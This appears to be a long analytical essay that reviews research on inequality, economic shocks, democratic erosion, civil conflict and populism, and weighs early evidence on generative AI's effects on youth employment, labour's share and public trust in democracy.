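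The study's most widely quoted figure is an AUC of 0.80, which means the model ranks an eroding country-year above a stable one four times out of five. It comes from a model with three predictors, the Gini coefficient, income per head and the year, and the year accounts for much of its predictive power. Each later year multiplies the odds of erosion by about 1.2. A rise of three Gini points multiplies them by 1.24, about the same increase as 14 months passing. Rau and Stokes interpret the time trend as contagion, with leaders copying one another, but the year would also reflect anything else that changed worldwide, including social media, the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and, in newer data, AI.

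### What a three-point rise in the Gini would do

Suppose AI raised the American Gini coefficient by three points, from 38.4 to 41.4. Whether it is likely to do so is a question for the evidence on jobs and incomes. Rau and Stokes's simplest model is:

log-odds of erosion = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

At 38.4 the sum is −2.361, which gives odds of 0.094 and a probability of 8.6 per cent (0.094 ÷ 1.094). The published figure is 8.4 per cent; the two differ because the printed coefficients are rounded. At 41.4 the sum is −2.160, the odds are 0.115 and the probability is 10.3 per cent. Given the statistical uncertainty in the slope, the probability at 41.4 could be anywhere from about 9.4 to 11.3 per cent.

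The chance that a new spell begins is much smaller. Odds of 0.094 mean 0.094 eroding years for every stable one, and a spell lasts nine years on average, so a new spell would begin after about 1.0 per cent of stable years. After the rise in inequality, this would be about 1.3 per cent. The chance that erosion begins within a decade would rise from about 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

This assumes that the association is causal, so that a country whose Gini rises to 41.4 takes on the risk of countries already at that level. Many very unequal democracies are in Latin America and southern Africa, where histories of coups, slavery or racial rule may have caused both the inequality and the weak institutions. Rau and Stokes partly answer this objection by showing that the association holds when they compare countries only within regions, and when they compare each country only with itself over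 time. They also doubt that erosion causes inequality, since incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, both of whom eroded democracy.

### Studies that find no effect of inequality

Ansell and Samuels (2018), in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, reached the opposite conclusion using more data. They followed more than 100 countries from 1960 onwards and tested whether higher inequality in a country predicted a lower democracy score five years later. Almost none of their results were statistically significant, whether they measured inequality of income, wealth or rural land, and whether they used democracy scores from Polity, Freedom House or V-Dem.

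Ansell and Samuels's estimates are also small enough to rule out a large average effect of inequality. A rise of three Gini points lowered a democracy's score on Polity's 21-point scale by about 0.07 points, and the confidence interval extends only to a drop of about 0.17. In high-income countries the estimated drop was somewhat larger, about 0.12 points, and statistically significant in two of three versions. Ansell and Samuels attribute the few significant results in their income-group tests to chance, and some false positives are expected with so many tests. Their theory also predicted harm in poor countries, not rich ones.

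According to the theory, wealthy people have little reason to undermine democracy even when inequality is high, because they dislike arbitrary rule and can usually protect their money through lobbying and tax planning. This may well be true, but it does not show that everyone else is content with democracy. In Rau and Stokes's account, voters who feel left behind, not the rich, elect a leader who promises to take on a corrupt establishment, and he attacks the courts with their approval.

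Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. Ansell and Samuels measured changes in a democracy score, averaging small gains and losses across all countries, while Rau and Stokes looked only for sustained decline. Inequality also changes slowly within a country. In Ansell and Samuels's data, the standard deviation is 2.3 Gini points within countries and 6.6 between them. Their design therefore has little variation to use, and the three-point rise in the example above would be a large change for one country. Their data also end around 2016, before several recent spells of erosion had ended. Rau and Stokes's comparison of each country with itself can use only countries that eroded in some years and not in others, which leaves at most 22.

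In Treisman's models, neither pre-tax nor post-tax inequality predicted democratic breakdown, and if anything more unequal democracies failed slightly less often. Inequality may help power-hungry leaders win office without helping them end democracy, but no study discussed here tests that directly. A sensible range for the effect of the three-point rise is therefore zero to the 1.7 percentage points in the example.

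### The dispute over whether erosion is real

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), questioned the data that most of this research depends on. V-Dem and Freedom House rely on experts' judgement, and their world averages have declined over the past decade. Little and Meng instead collected data that require little judgement. They found that ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, winners' vote shares have if anything shrunk, and leaders evade term limits no more often than before. More journalists are in prison, but fewer are killed for their work.

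Little and Meng offer two explanations for why expert ratings of democracy have fallen more than objective measures. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the objective measures miss, or years of alarming news coverage may have led experts to rate more harshly. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are always strict, but it assumes that nobody's standards change over time. Little and Meng think that changing standards explain at least part of the gap.

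V-Dem's researchers tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide leads their experts to rate their own countries lower. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 of the experts, about a fifth of those coding in 2024, and 88 per cent thought that democracy had declined worldwide in the past decade. Half of them, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country. Their ratings were only 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not statistically significant, although the same question did lower their opinion of local restaurants.

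The experiment is reassuring about small nudges but less so about large ones, because both groups had spent ten years reading about democratic decline, and changing the order of two questions cannot undo that. The scores the experts had actually given their countries are more informative. These were more closely related to the experts' opinions of the local trend than to their opinions of the global one, although the global opinions still had some connection.

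Other replies reach different conclusions. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* uses surveys of political scientists about American democracy and finds that V-Dem coders were no more pessimistic than their colleagues. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* uses observable facts to estimate what the expert scores should be, and finds either no change or a modest decline in the world's average level of democracy.

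Little and Meng's criticism about coder bias is more serious for the time trend than for the link with inequality. If experts everywhere became harsher, erosion would appear to increase over time, and the model would attribute that increase to the effect of the year. Coder bias would create a false link with inequality only if experts became harsher about unequal countries in particular. Anyone looking for AI's influence in the time trend would first have to rule out a change in how experts code countries.

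### The United States as a test case

Scholars have used these methods to reach very different conclusions about the United States. Treisman estimated that a country with American income, growth and history had a one in 2,500 chance of ceasing to be a democracy, on Polity's definition, in a given year. Germany's figure in 1932 was 115 times higher. The American economy would have had to shrink by 62 per cent for the risk to match that of Chile in 1972, the year before its coup.

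Barbara Walter, a political scientist who had served on the Task Force, warned in her 2022 book *How Civil Wars Start* that the United States was in danger of civil war. She relied partly on the country's Polity score, which had dropped into the middle range. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, lowered the score from +10 to +8 in 2016, when it judged that politics had become factional, and to +5 at the end of 2020, one point below its threshold for democracy. It raised the score back to +8 in 2021.

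Both conclusions go beyond the available evidence. No democracy as rich as the United States had failed in Treisman's data, so his model had to extrapolate from poorer countries, and the precise figure of 0.0004 depends on the shape of the curve it used. Walter's warning has the same problem, because forecasters have no rich factional democracy to learn from. The warning also gives little weight to the model's other predictors, such as infant mortality, which is low in the United States by world standards. The United States held the middle-range score for only months, and Treisman considers that score inconsistent with Polity's own rules. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (2024), he adds that civil wars often follow polarisation but most polarised countries never have one.

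Treisman's estimate of one in 2,500 also looks low beside the evidence on erosion. If about 1.0 per cent of stable years lead into a spell of erosion, and about half of declining democracies break down (15 out of 28 in Nord and colleagues' count), the risk of breakdown would be about one in 190 a year. This is only a rough check, because the two rates come from different lists of cases. Treisman's figure is lower because his model treats wealth and two centuries of elections as protective.

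Ratings for 2025 are early evidence of how well that protection is working. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Pew Research Center, 2026) compares the main ratings, including the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) Democracy Index.

| Rating | Scale | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
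| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 90 | 84 | 81 | Free |
| EIU Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | Flawed democracy |
| Polity | −10 to +10 | +10 | In transition | 0 | Not a democracy |

All four scores fell. V-Dem's index lost almost a quarter of its value in one year, while Freedom House's and the EIU's lost less than 4 per cent. V-Dem reports that only 36 of its 25,464 yearly observations since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. Its uncertainty range for 2025, 0.51 to 0.62, is well below the 2024 score. The decline in V-Dem's index is concentrated in checks on the president, individual liberties and freedom of expression, which the index weights heavily. V-Dem scores its indicators on elections only in election years, so they still describe the 2024 vote.

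Experts' slowly changing standards are very unlikely to explain this fall, since the next-largest fall on the same index that year was only a third as big. Partisan dislike of one president might have some influence, and the experiment on V-Dem's coders did not test for that. American democracy still works by Little and Meng's main standard, because the president's party lost the presidency in 2020 and 2024.

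The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, records a "Presidential Coup" on 20 January 2025 and an adverse regime change, while the other three organisations still class the United States as a democracy or a free country. The Center lost its US government funding in 2020 and no longer publishes annual updates, which is why Pew left Polity's scores out of its charts. On the other three ratings, the United States has not had the breakdown that Treisman thought so improbable, but it has had the erosion that is fairly common in unequal democracies under Rau and Stokes's model.

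The yearly scores show little sign of AI's influence. V-Dem's index for the United States fell most steeply in 2017 and 2025, the years in which Donald Trump took office, and the first fall came five years before ChatGPT. Inequality, income and the age of a democracy barely change from one year to the next, so they cannot explain the timing, though they may explain why a leader found the country vulnerable. If AI's effect through inequality were the size of the one in the worked example, under two percentage points, it would be too small to detect among changes this large.

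## What past economic shocks did to violence and votes

Droughts and collapses in the world coffee price change incomes suddenly and for reasons outside local control, so researchers have used them as natural experiments to study violence. They have used import competition and factory robots in the same way to explain how people vote. None of these shocks came from AI, but AI might also cut wages or enrich the owners of capital.

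### Why a boom can cause fighting

Under Collier and Hoeffler's opportunity cost mechanism, low wages make fighters cheaper to recruit. Under the rapacity mechanism, people are more likely to fight when there is more wealth to seize. A boom often raises both wages and wealth, so its overall effect on violence is not obvious. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó 2008, published in a journal in 2011) works out which mechanism should have the larger effect.

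They model a small country that trades at world prices. One industry, such as oil, uses a lot of capital per worker, and another, such as coffee growing, uses a lot of labour. Workers can take a job in either industry or turn to what the model calls appropriation, which produces nothing and takes a share of everyone else's income. This could mean robbery or service in a rebel army that taxes the territory it holds. Workers keep moving into appropriation until it pays no better than a job:

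(A ÷ Lₐ) × (rK + w(L − Lₐ)) = (1 − A) × w

Here L is the number of workers, Lₐ the number who loot, K the stock of capital, r the return on a unit of capital, w the wage, and A the fraction of all income that the looters take. The left side is one looter's share of the loot. The right side is a worker's wage after losses to looting. The equation simplifies to:

A = Lₐ ÷ ((r/w) × K + L)

For a given number of workers and stock of capital, the amount of looting depends only on r/w, the return on capital relative to the wage. If both doubled, the gains from looting would double too, so nobody would have a reason to switch between work and looting.

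When oil prices rise, the oil industry expands and coffee farms shrink. For each unit of capital, the farms release more workers than the oil firms can employ at the old wage, so wages fall, the return on capital rises, and looting increases. A rise in coffee prices has the opposite effect.

In one of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's numerical examples, a small price rise increases the number of looters by a third. The country has 100 workers and 100 units of capital. Under their formula for how much a given number of looters can take, the number of looters equals 100 × (r/w) − 50, where r is the return on capital and w is the wage. If r/w is 0.8, 30 people loot and take 17 per cent of income. A 4 per cent rise in the price of the capital-intensive good raises r/w to 0.9, and then 40 people loot and take 21 per cent. They chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them for any country.

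In the model, better technology in the capital-intensive industry has the same effect as a higher price for that industry's output, even if it does not replace workers directly. In one example, productivity gains of up to about 5 per cent in that industry raise the country's total output, but larger gains reduce it because so many people leave productive work. Wage subsidies reduce looting, but giving everyone the same lump sum does not, because people receive it whether they work or loot.

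The model can predict more looting even when wages rise, as they often do during real oil booms. Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that this can happen if capital cannot move between industries in the short run, because returns to capital then rise by more than wages. The result depends on fighting being more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole. If rebels came to rely mainly on drones and other equipment, a higher return on capital would make rebellion more expensive, and the prediction would reverse.

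### Rainfall and conflict in Africa

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) studied 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. Comparing growth with conflict directly would be misleading because war, and even the expectation of war, damages the economy. The paper therefore used changes in rainfall, which no government or rebel group could control. Few African farms had irrigation, so dry years reduced national income. The paper first estimated how much changes in rainfall affected growth, then tested whether the part of growth explained by rainfall predicted conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths a year.

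"Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict" (2004) found that when growth in African countries fell by five percentage points, the probability of conflict the following year rose by more than 12 points, compared with an average probability of 27 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 24 points. The effect was about the same in richer and more democratic African countries as in the rest.

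The finding depends entirely on rainfall, since growth on its own did not significantly predict conflict. But rainfall predicted growth only weakly. Its F-statistic, a measure of predictive strength, was 4.5, and economists usually want at least 10. In *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Miguel writes that the link between rainfall and growth is also weaker in other regions, where less of the economy depends on rain.

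Ciccone (2011) raised a more basic objection in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*. Miguel and colleagues had measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next. Since rainfall tends to return to normal, a sharp fall may mean only that the previous year was unusually wet. When Ciccone used the amount of rain instead, he found that conflict tended to follow heavy rain two years earlier rather than a recent drought, a pattern the opportunity cost mechanism does not predict. In data extended to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

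Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the amount of rain could also be used to predict growth, the first step of their method. Using it, they estimated an effect of growth on conflict that was about a quarter smaller than before and borderline significant (p = 0.053). But they also found that rainfall no longer predicted African growth after 1999, so it can't be used to test the theory in later years. The newest conflict data also had a correlation of only 0.85 with the version they had used in 2004. Because the result is so sensitive to the choice of data and method, it only weakly supports the opportunity cost mechanism.

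Droughts are also a poor analogy for AI because they end. A farmer whose crop fails still has land that will be valuable next year, but a clerk whose occupation disappears may never recover the income. Commodity price shocks typically last much longer than rainfall shocks, as Ciccone notes, so studies of prices are more relevant to AI.

### Coffee, oil and other commodities

Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite a test of their theory in Colombia, where guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army had been fighting for decades. Economists used data on more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 to compare places that grew a lot of coffee with places that grew little or none as the world price changed. The price fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003, which led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 14 per cent more deaths in the average coffee municipality, relative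 to places without coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas, as the opportunity cost mechanism predicts.

Oil prices had the opposite effect. They rose by 137 per cent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality rose by an extra 14 per cent. Local governments there received more oil revenue, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased, which suggests that armed groups were after the money. Coal and gold prices affected violence in the same direction as oil prices, while sugar, banana, palm oil and tobacco prices affected it in the same direction as coffee prices.

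The Colombian war was already under way, so these results show that shocks can intensify a war but not that they can start one. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) tested both possibilities with export price data. Price shocks had no effect on new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries already at high risk. Rising prices made existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly, but the effect was weak.

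*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone 2025) reanalyses Bazzi and Blattman's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Bazzi and Blattman had combined the prices of each country's exports into an index and updated each product's weight as its share of exports changed. Ciccone argues that this index responds to quantities as well as prices. A country sliding towards war may export less coffee before the fighting starts, and this would change the index even if world prices stayed the same.

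With fixed weights, Ciccone estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in agricultural prices reduced the risk of civil war onset by about 30 per cent. With updated weights, the effect was generally less than half as large and not statistically significant. Fixed weights isolate the effect of prices better, so his estimate is more credible for agriculture. The absolute effect is still modest. In a country with an annual risk of 2 per cent, a fall in prices of the same size would raise the risk to about 2.6 per cent. His combined index for minerals, metals, oil and gas mostly had no significant effect, although combining them may have hidden differences. His results on the outbreak of war therefore support the opportunity cost mechanism more than the rapacity mechanism.

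Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, gathered 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and conflict. Price changes had no effect on average, because the effects of different commodities cancelled out. The table gives estimates from their June 2020 draft. Each is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, after a one-standard-deviation rise in price. The fixed-effects average describes the studies in the sample. The random-effects average allows the true effect to differ between places, so it is a better guide to new cases.

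| Commodity | Estimates | Fixed-effects average | Random-effects average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 45 | −0.021 (p < 0.001) | −0.009 (p = 0.165) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 (p = 0.001) | +0.010 (p = 0.001) |
| Minerals mined by hand | 16 | +0.004 (p = 0.027) | +0.004 (p = 0.071) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 (p = 0.896) | +0.003 (p = 0.402) |
| Several types together | 10 | +0.004 (p = 0.592) | +0.006 (p = 0.726) |

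These effects are small per standard deviation of price, but prices can move by many standard deviations. Blair and colleagues use the agricultural estimate of −0.021 to calculate that the 190 per cent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent.

The random-effects average for agriculture is less than half as large and not statistically significant, so a researcher could not confidently predict the effect of a change in a crop's price in a country outside the sample. Some of the variation fits the theory. One study found that higher banana prices increased conflict only where large plantations grew the crop, and plantations need fewer workers than small farms.

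Some minerals are also easier to steal than others. Rebels can carry away diamonds dug by hand, but running a commercial mine takes engineers and heavy equipment. Blair and colleagues suggest that this may be why commercial minerals showed no effect, though they had only four estimates.

Blair and colleagues note in a later draft that the countries in these studies were, on average, about 40 per cent as wealthy as the world average and two-thirds more prone to conflict. Even within poor countries, the same price change can raise some people's incomes and reduce what others can afford. *Food fights*, an International Growth Centre (IGC) article, reports that higher world food prices reduced large-scale conflict in African farming areas but increased it in cities, where most people buy their food.

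### Trade, robots and votes in rich democracies

In rich democracies, researchers have mostly studied how economic shocks affect votes. In 2021 Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig published a study of industrial robots in 13 western European countries. They scored each voter's exposure to robots by combining estimates of which jobs a similar person would probably have held before robots became common, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the voter's country was installing robots. People with higher scores were more likely to support the radical right. Because the scores used past job patterns, they covered people who had lost a factory job or might once have had one, as well as current factory workers.

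A systematic review found 36 natural experiments on economic insecurity and populism, most of them from western Europe and North America. It defined populism as politics that sets a pure people against a corrupt elite. Thirteen studies examined import competition, especially from China, and others examined automation, austerity, bank failures and foreign-currency debt. All 36 found that insecurity increased support for populists, and several estimated that it accounted for about a third of a recent surge in that support.

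Such unanimity is suspicious, and tests found publication bias, meaning that researchers or journals had favoured positive results. Of the 144 estimates in the 36 studies, 96 were significant in the expected direction, 41 were insignificant and seven were significant in the opposite direction. Correcting for the bias cut the average partial correlation between insecurity and populism from 0.058 to 0.016, which was still significant. These correlations cannot be converted into votes, so nobody can calculate how far to lower the one-third estimate, but it is probably too high.

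Economic insecurity does not always benefit the same parties. About 65 per cent of the estimates for right-wing populism were positive and significant, compared with 40 per cent for left-wing populism. In the United States, people who had lost out from trade helped the Democrats in presidential elections before 2012 and the Republicans afterwards. In places that had lost manufacturing, white voters moved towards Donald Trump in 2016 and non-white voters towards the Democrats. Six studies found that economic shocks affected voting partly by changing cultural attitudes, for instance by making people more nativist.

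All of these studies measured votes or attitudes, not what populists did in office. In Rau and Stokes's account of democratic erosion, voters who feel left behind elect a leader who then attacks the courts. But many populists never win power, and some leave the courts and elections intact when they do.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Applying these findings to AI is an inference. If AI lowered the wages of young workers in a poor country with a weak army and raised the profits of local firms, the ratio of returns on capital to wages (r/w in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model) would rise. Young men would give up less by joining a rebel group, and the group would have more to seize, so both would increase the risk of violence. In Colombia, by contrast, the coffee shock worked mainly through wages and the oil shock mainly through wealth.

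AI profits would encourage rebellion only if rebels could seize them. If a company abroad sold the AI service that replaced a country's call-centre workers, wages would fall at home while the profits accumulated in another country. Only the opportunity cost mechanism would then apply, because workers would have less income to lose by fighting. AI firms inside the country might also be hard to loot, more like a commercial mine than a diamond field, but a government could tax them, which would make control of the state more valuable. AI could also reduce the risk of violence. If it helped smallholders grow more per worker, it would raise productivity in a labour-intensive industry, which in the model leads to less violence.

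In rich countries, the natural experiments link economic shocks to votes but provide no evidence that such shocks cause civil war. Large job losses from AI might therefore increase support for parties that attack established institutions, as imports and robots apparently did. Whether this would weaken democracy depends on which parties won and what they did in power.

AI may reduce the incomes of different people than past shocks did. The Colombian coffee crash hit rural labourers who lived near armed groups that needed recruits. Current AI is best at office work, much of it done by urban graduates, who may be less willing to join a guerrilla army. But educated people vote at higher rates, so a shock to office workers could affect elections more than its size suggests.

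Welfare states also change the effect of economic shocks. The studies of populism found that redistribution reduced support for populists, and that austerity was among the causes most consistently linked to that support. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model implies that flat payments would not reduce looting, because looting depends on wages. Both results could hold, because a payment can make voters feel more secure without making a job more attractive than robbery. Few poor countries could afford large payments.

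AI might also spread faster than earlier shocks, or more slowly. Industrial robots took decades to spread through European factories, which gave many workers time to retire or retrain. AI that does office work needs no new factory, so employers could adopt it more quickly. If they kept their current staff but mostly stopped hiring, job losses would build up gradually and fall on young people looking for their first job. None of the studies measured how the speed of a shock changes its effects.

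Most of the price studies also compare places that a shock hit hard with places that it hit less. The Colombian study estimated how much more violent coffee areas became than other areas, not how much violence rose in the country as a whole. Some armed groups may have moved into coffee areas from elsewhere, which would make the national increase smaller. If AI affected nearly every district at once, few places would be left for comparison, and the old estimates could be too high or too low for predicting its effects.

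## Jobs, incomes and public attitudes since generative AI

By mid-2026, economists had found no widespread job losses from generative AI in the United States, France or Canada. But employers were hiring fewer young people, and in the United States and France the drop was steepest in the jobs AI does best. Nearly all the detailed studies cover rich countries, where civil war is rare, so their findings are mainly relevant to elections and democratic erosion.

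### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, roughly the share of a job's tasks that a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed group still rose by about 4 per cent.

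Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more.

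The 21-point difference is large for the young workers concerned but small for the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the effect would be at most 1.2 per cent of the sample's jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21).

One result does point towards AI as the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, with no similar decline in the second. Higher interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously explain this difference.

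Other results cast doubt on whether AI reduced young people's employment. In the main regression, young employment in the most exposed group of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halved the gap to about 9 points, which was only borderline significant. Either the market for young graduates weakened for some other reason, or AI affects graduate work most and the comparison removed part of AI's real effect.

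Timing is another problem. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. In their view, firms had already frozen hiring, and employment dropped later as workers left without being replaced. This explains well how the gap began, but it is a weaker explanation for why the gap was still widening in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

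Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in government data and in earlier recessions. They compared exposed industries with others, and workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, employment of young workers in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to these comparison groups. The same calculation gives a fall of 15 per cent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 per cent for 2008–09, both before generative AI. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but this time their employment held up.

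So employers treated young office workers in 2023–25 much as they do in a recession, although there was no recession. AI plausibly played a part. But in a second government source the gap was about 12 per cent, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant 2 per cent when Meng and Chen weighted the data differently. They conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI.

### France, Canada and Scandinavia

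French firms have also cut back on hiring. *Generative AI* (2026), a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined administrative records of hires and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026), the study found about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and journalism. People in this age group also left permanent jobs less often, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Because fewer people left, total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

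The pattern in Canada is close to the reverse. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026, which found that youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs that AI might replace. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people then. He also says US tariffs and swings in immigration make any effect of AI hard to isolate.

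| Country | What researchers measured | Jobs most exposed to AI | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15–29, 2022 to 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The rows of the table are not directly comparable, because a 28 per cent drop in hires reduces the number of people in work by far less than 28 per cent. Hiring rates also do not always show what happens to people already out of work. The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find a job.

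Scandinavian studies disagree as well. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that in Sweden, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 6.5 per cent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer. Comparing jobs at the same employer removes the effect of anything that hits the whole company at once, such as a loss of customers. Meng and Chen cite a Danish study that found no decline in young workers' employment linked to their workplace's adoption of AI.

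The French Treasury's review *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. In principle, AI could replace some workers and, by raising productivity, lead firms to hire others. So far the shock has been gradual, with employers keeping most of their staff and hiring fewer newcomers.

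### Labour's share and inequality

Labour's share is the part of national income that employees receive as pay; most of the rest goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. In the United States it had been falling since about 2000, so a further fall in the 2020s would not by itself show an effect of AI. The evidence is clearer within a single industry. According to INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, value added by computer programming firms has been rising in both the United States and France while their employment has been falling. Labour's share in that industry therefore shrank unless pay per programmer rose enough to make up the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted employment rather than base pay, so a large rise in pay is unlikely.

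Programming is a small industry, but if the pattern spread, more income would go to shareholders, who are mostly wealthy already. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the cost of training and running AI has concentrated capital, which gives technology companies a stronger interest in controlling the agencies that regulate them.

AI could also narrow inequality. The workers most exposed to it include many graduates, who earn more than average, so a fall in their pay would bring them closer to everyone else. AI can also help beginners catch up with experienced workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by more than 5,000 customer-support agents by about 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent for novices. But an assistant that makes novices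 perform like veterans may also let the firm employ fewer novices, which would widen the gap between people with jobs and people without, even as the gap between workers narrowed.

Nobody yet knows, therefore, whether AI will raise the Gini coefficient at all, let alone by the three points in the earlier example of American erosion. Measured inequality could even fall because graduates' incomes had fallen relative to other people's. Rau and Stokes's model would then predict less erosion, even though the country would have a new group of disappointed voters.

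### Growth in the other direction

In most of the statistical models, AI-led growth would reduce the risk of democratic breakdown and civil war. If AI added one percentage point to a country's annual growth for ten years, income per head would end up about 10 per cent higher. On Treisman's estimates, the faster growth would cut the yearly chance of democratic breakdown by about 8 per cent and the higher income would cut it by about another 6 per cent, for a combined cut of about 13 per cent. A young democracy's annual risk would fall from 2 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that each additional point of growth lowers the odds of civil war by about 11 per cent.

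Few firms have seen much of this growth so far. In an early 2026 Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, two-thirds were using generative AI, but only 31 per cent of those had noticed productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The firms expect larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on jobs.

INSEE warns that a sharp correction in the AI market would have a major impact on the American economy, though it notes that the International Monetary Fund considers a bubble less likely than in the dot-com years. An American slump would also hurt countries that export to the United States, including poor, young democracies that had gained little from the boom.

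### What people think AI will do to jobs

Public opinion about AI and jobs has changed sooner than the labour market. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) uses a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, more people thought AI destroys jobs than creates them. Those who thought it destroys jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics related to technology, even after the researchers controlled for politics, education and similar differences.

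The survey cannot show which belief came first, since people disillusioned with government may also expect the worst of AI. The team therefore ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Each participant read a description of a future in which AI either replaces human workers or creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to get involved in political decisions about AI. This is good evidence that beliefs about AI's effect on jobs can affect trust. But because the experiments compared two opposite descriptions, some of the difference may come from good news raising trust rather than bad news lowering it.

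Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked why parties had not exploited these fears. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Before the experiment, 66 per cent of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the same group, 64 per cent said politicians should intervene.

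The other participants each read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement did not significantly increase people's willingness to sign any petition, and the other two lowered it by about 3 points. Readers also tended to move away from their initial view, which left opinion less polarised.

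Battiston and colleagues think parties are cautious because nobody knows yet who will win and lose from AI, so a party cannot tell which voters to appeal to, and because strong claims seem to push people towards the middle. They also cite research in which candidates gained less support by promising to protect workers from AI than from offshoring. Populists can still blame lost jobs more easily on foreign competitors and immigrants than on AI.

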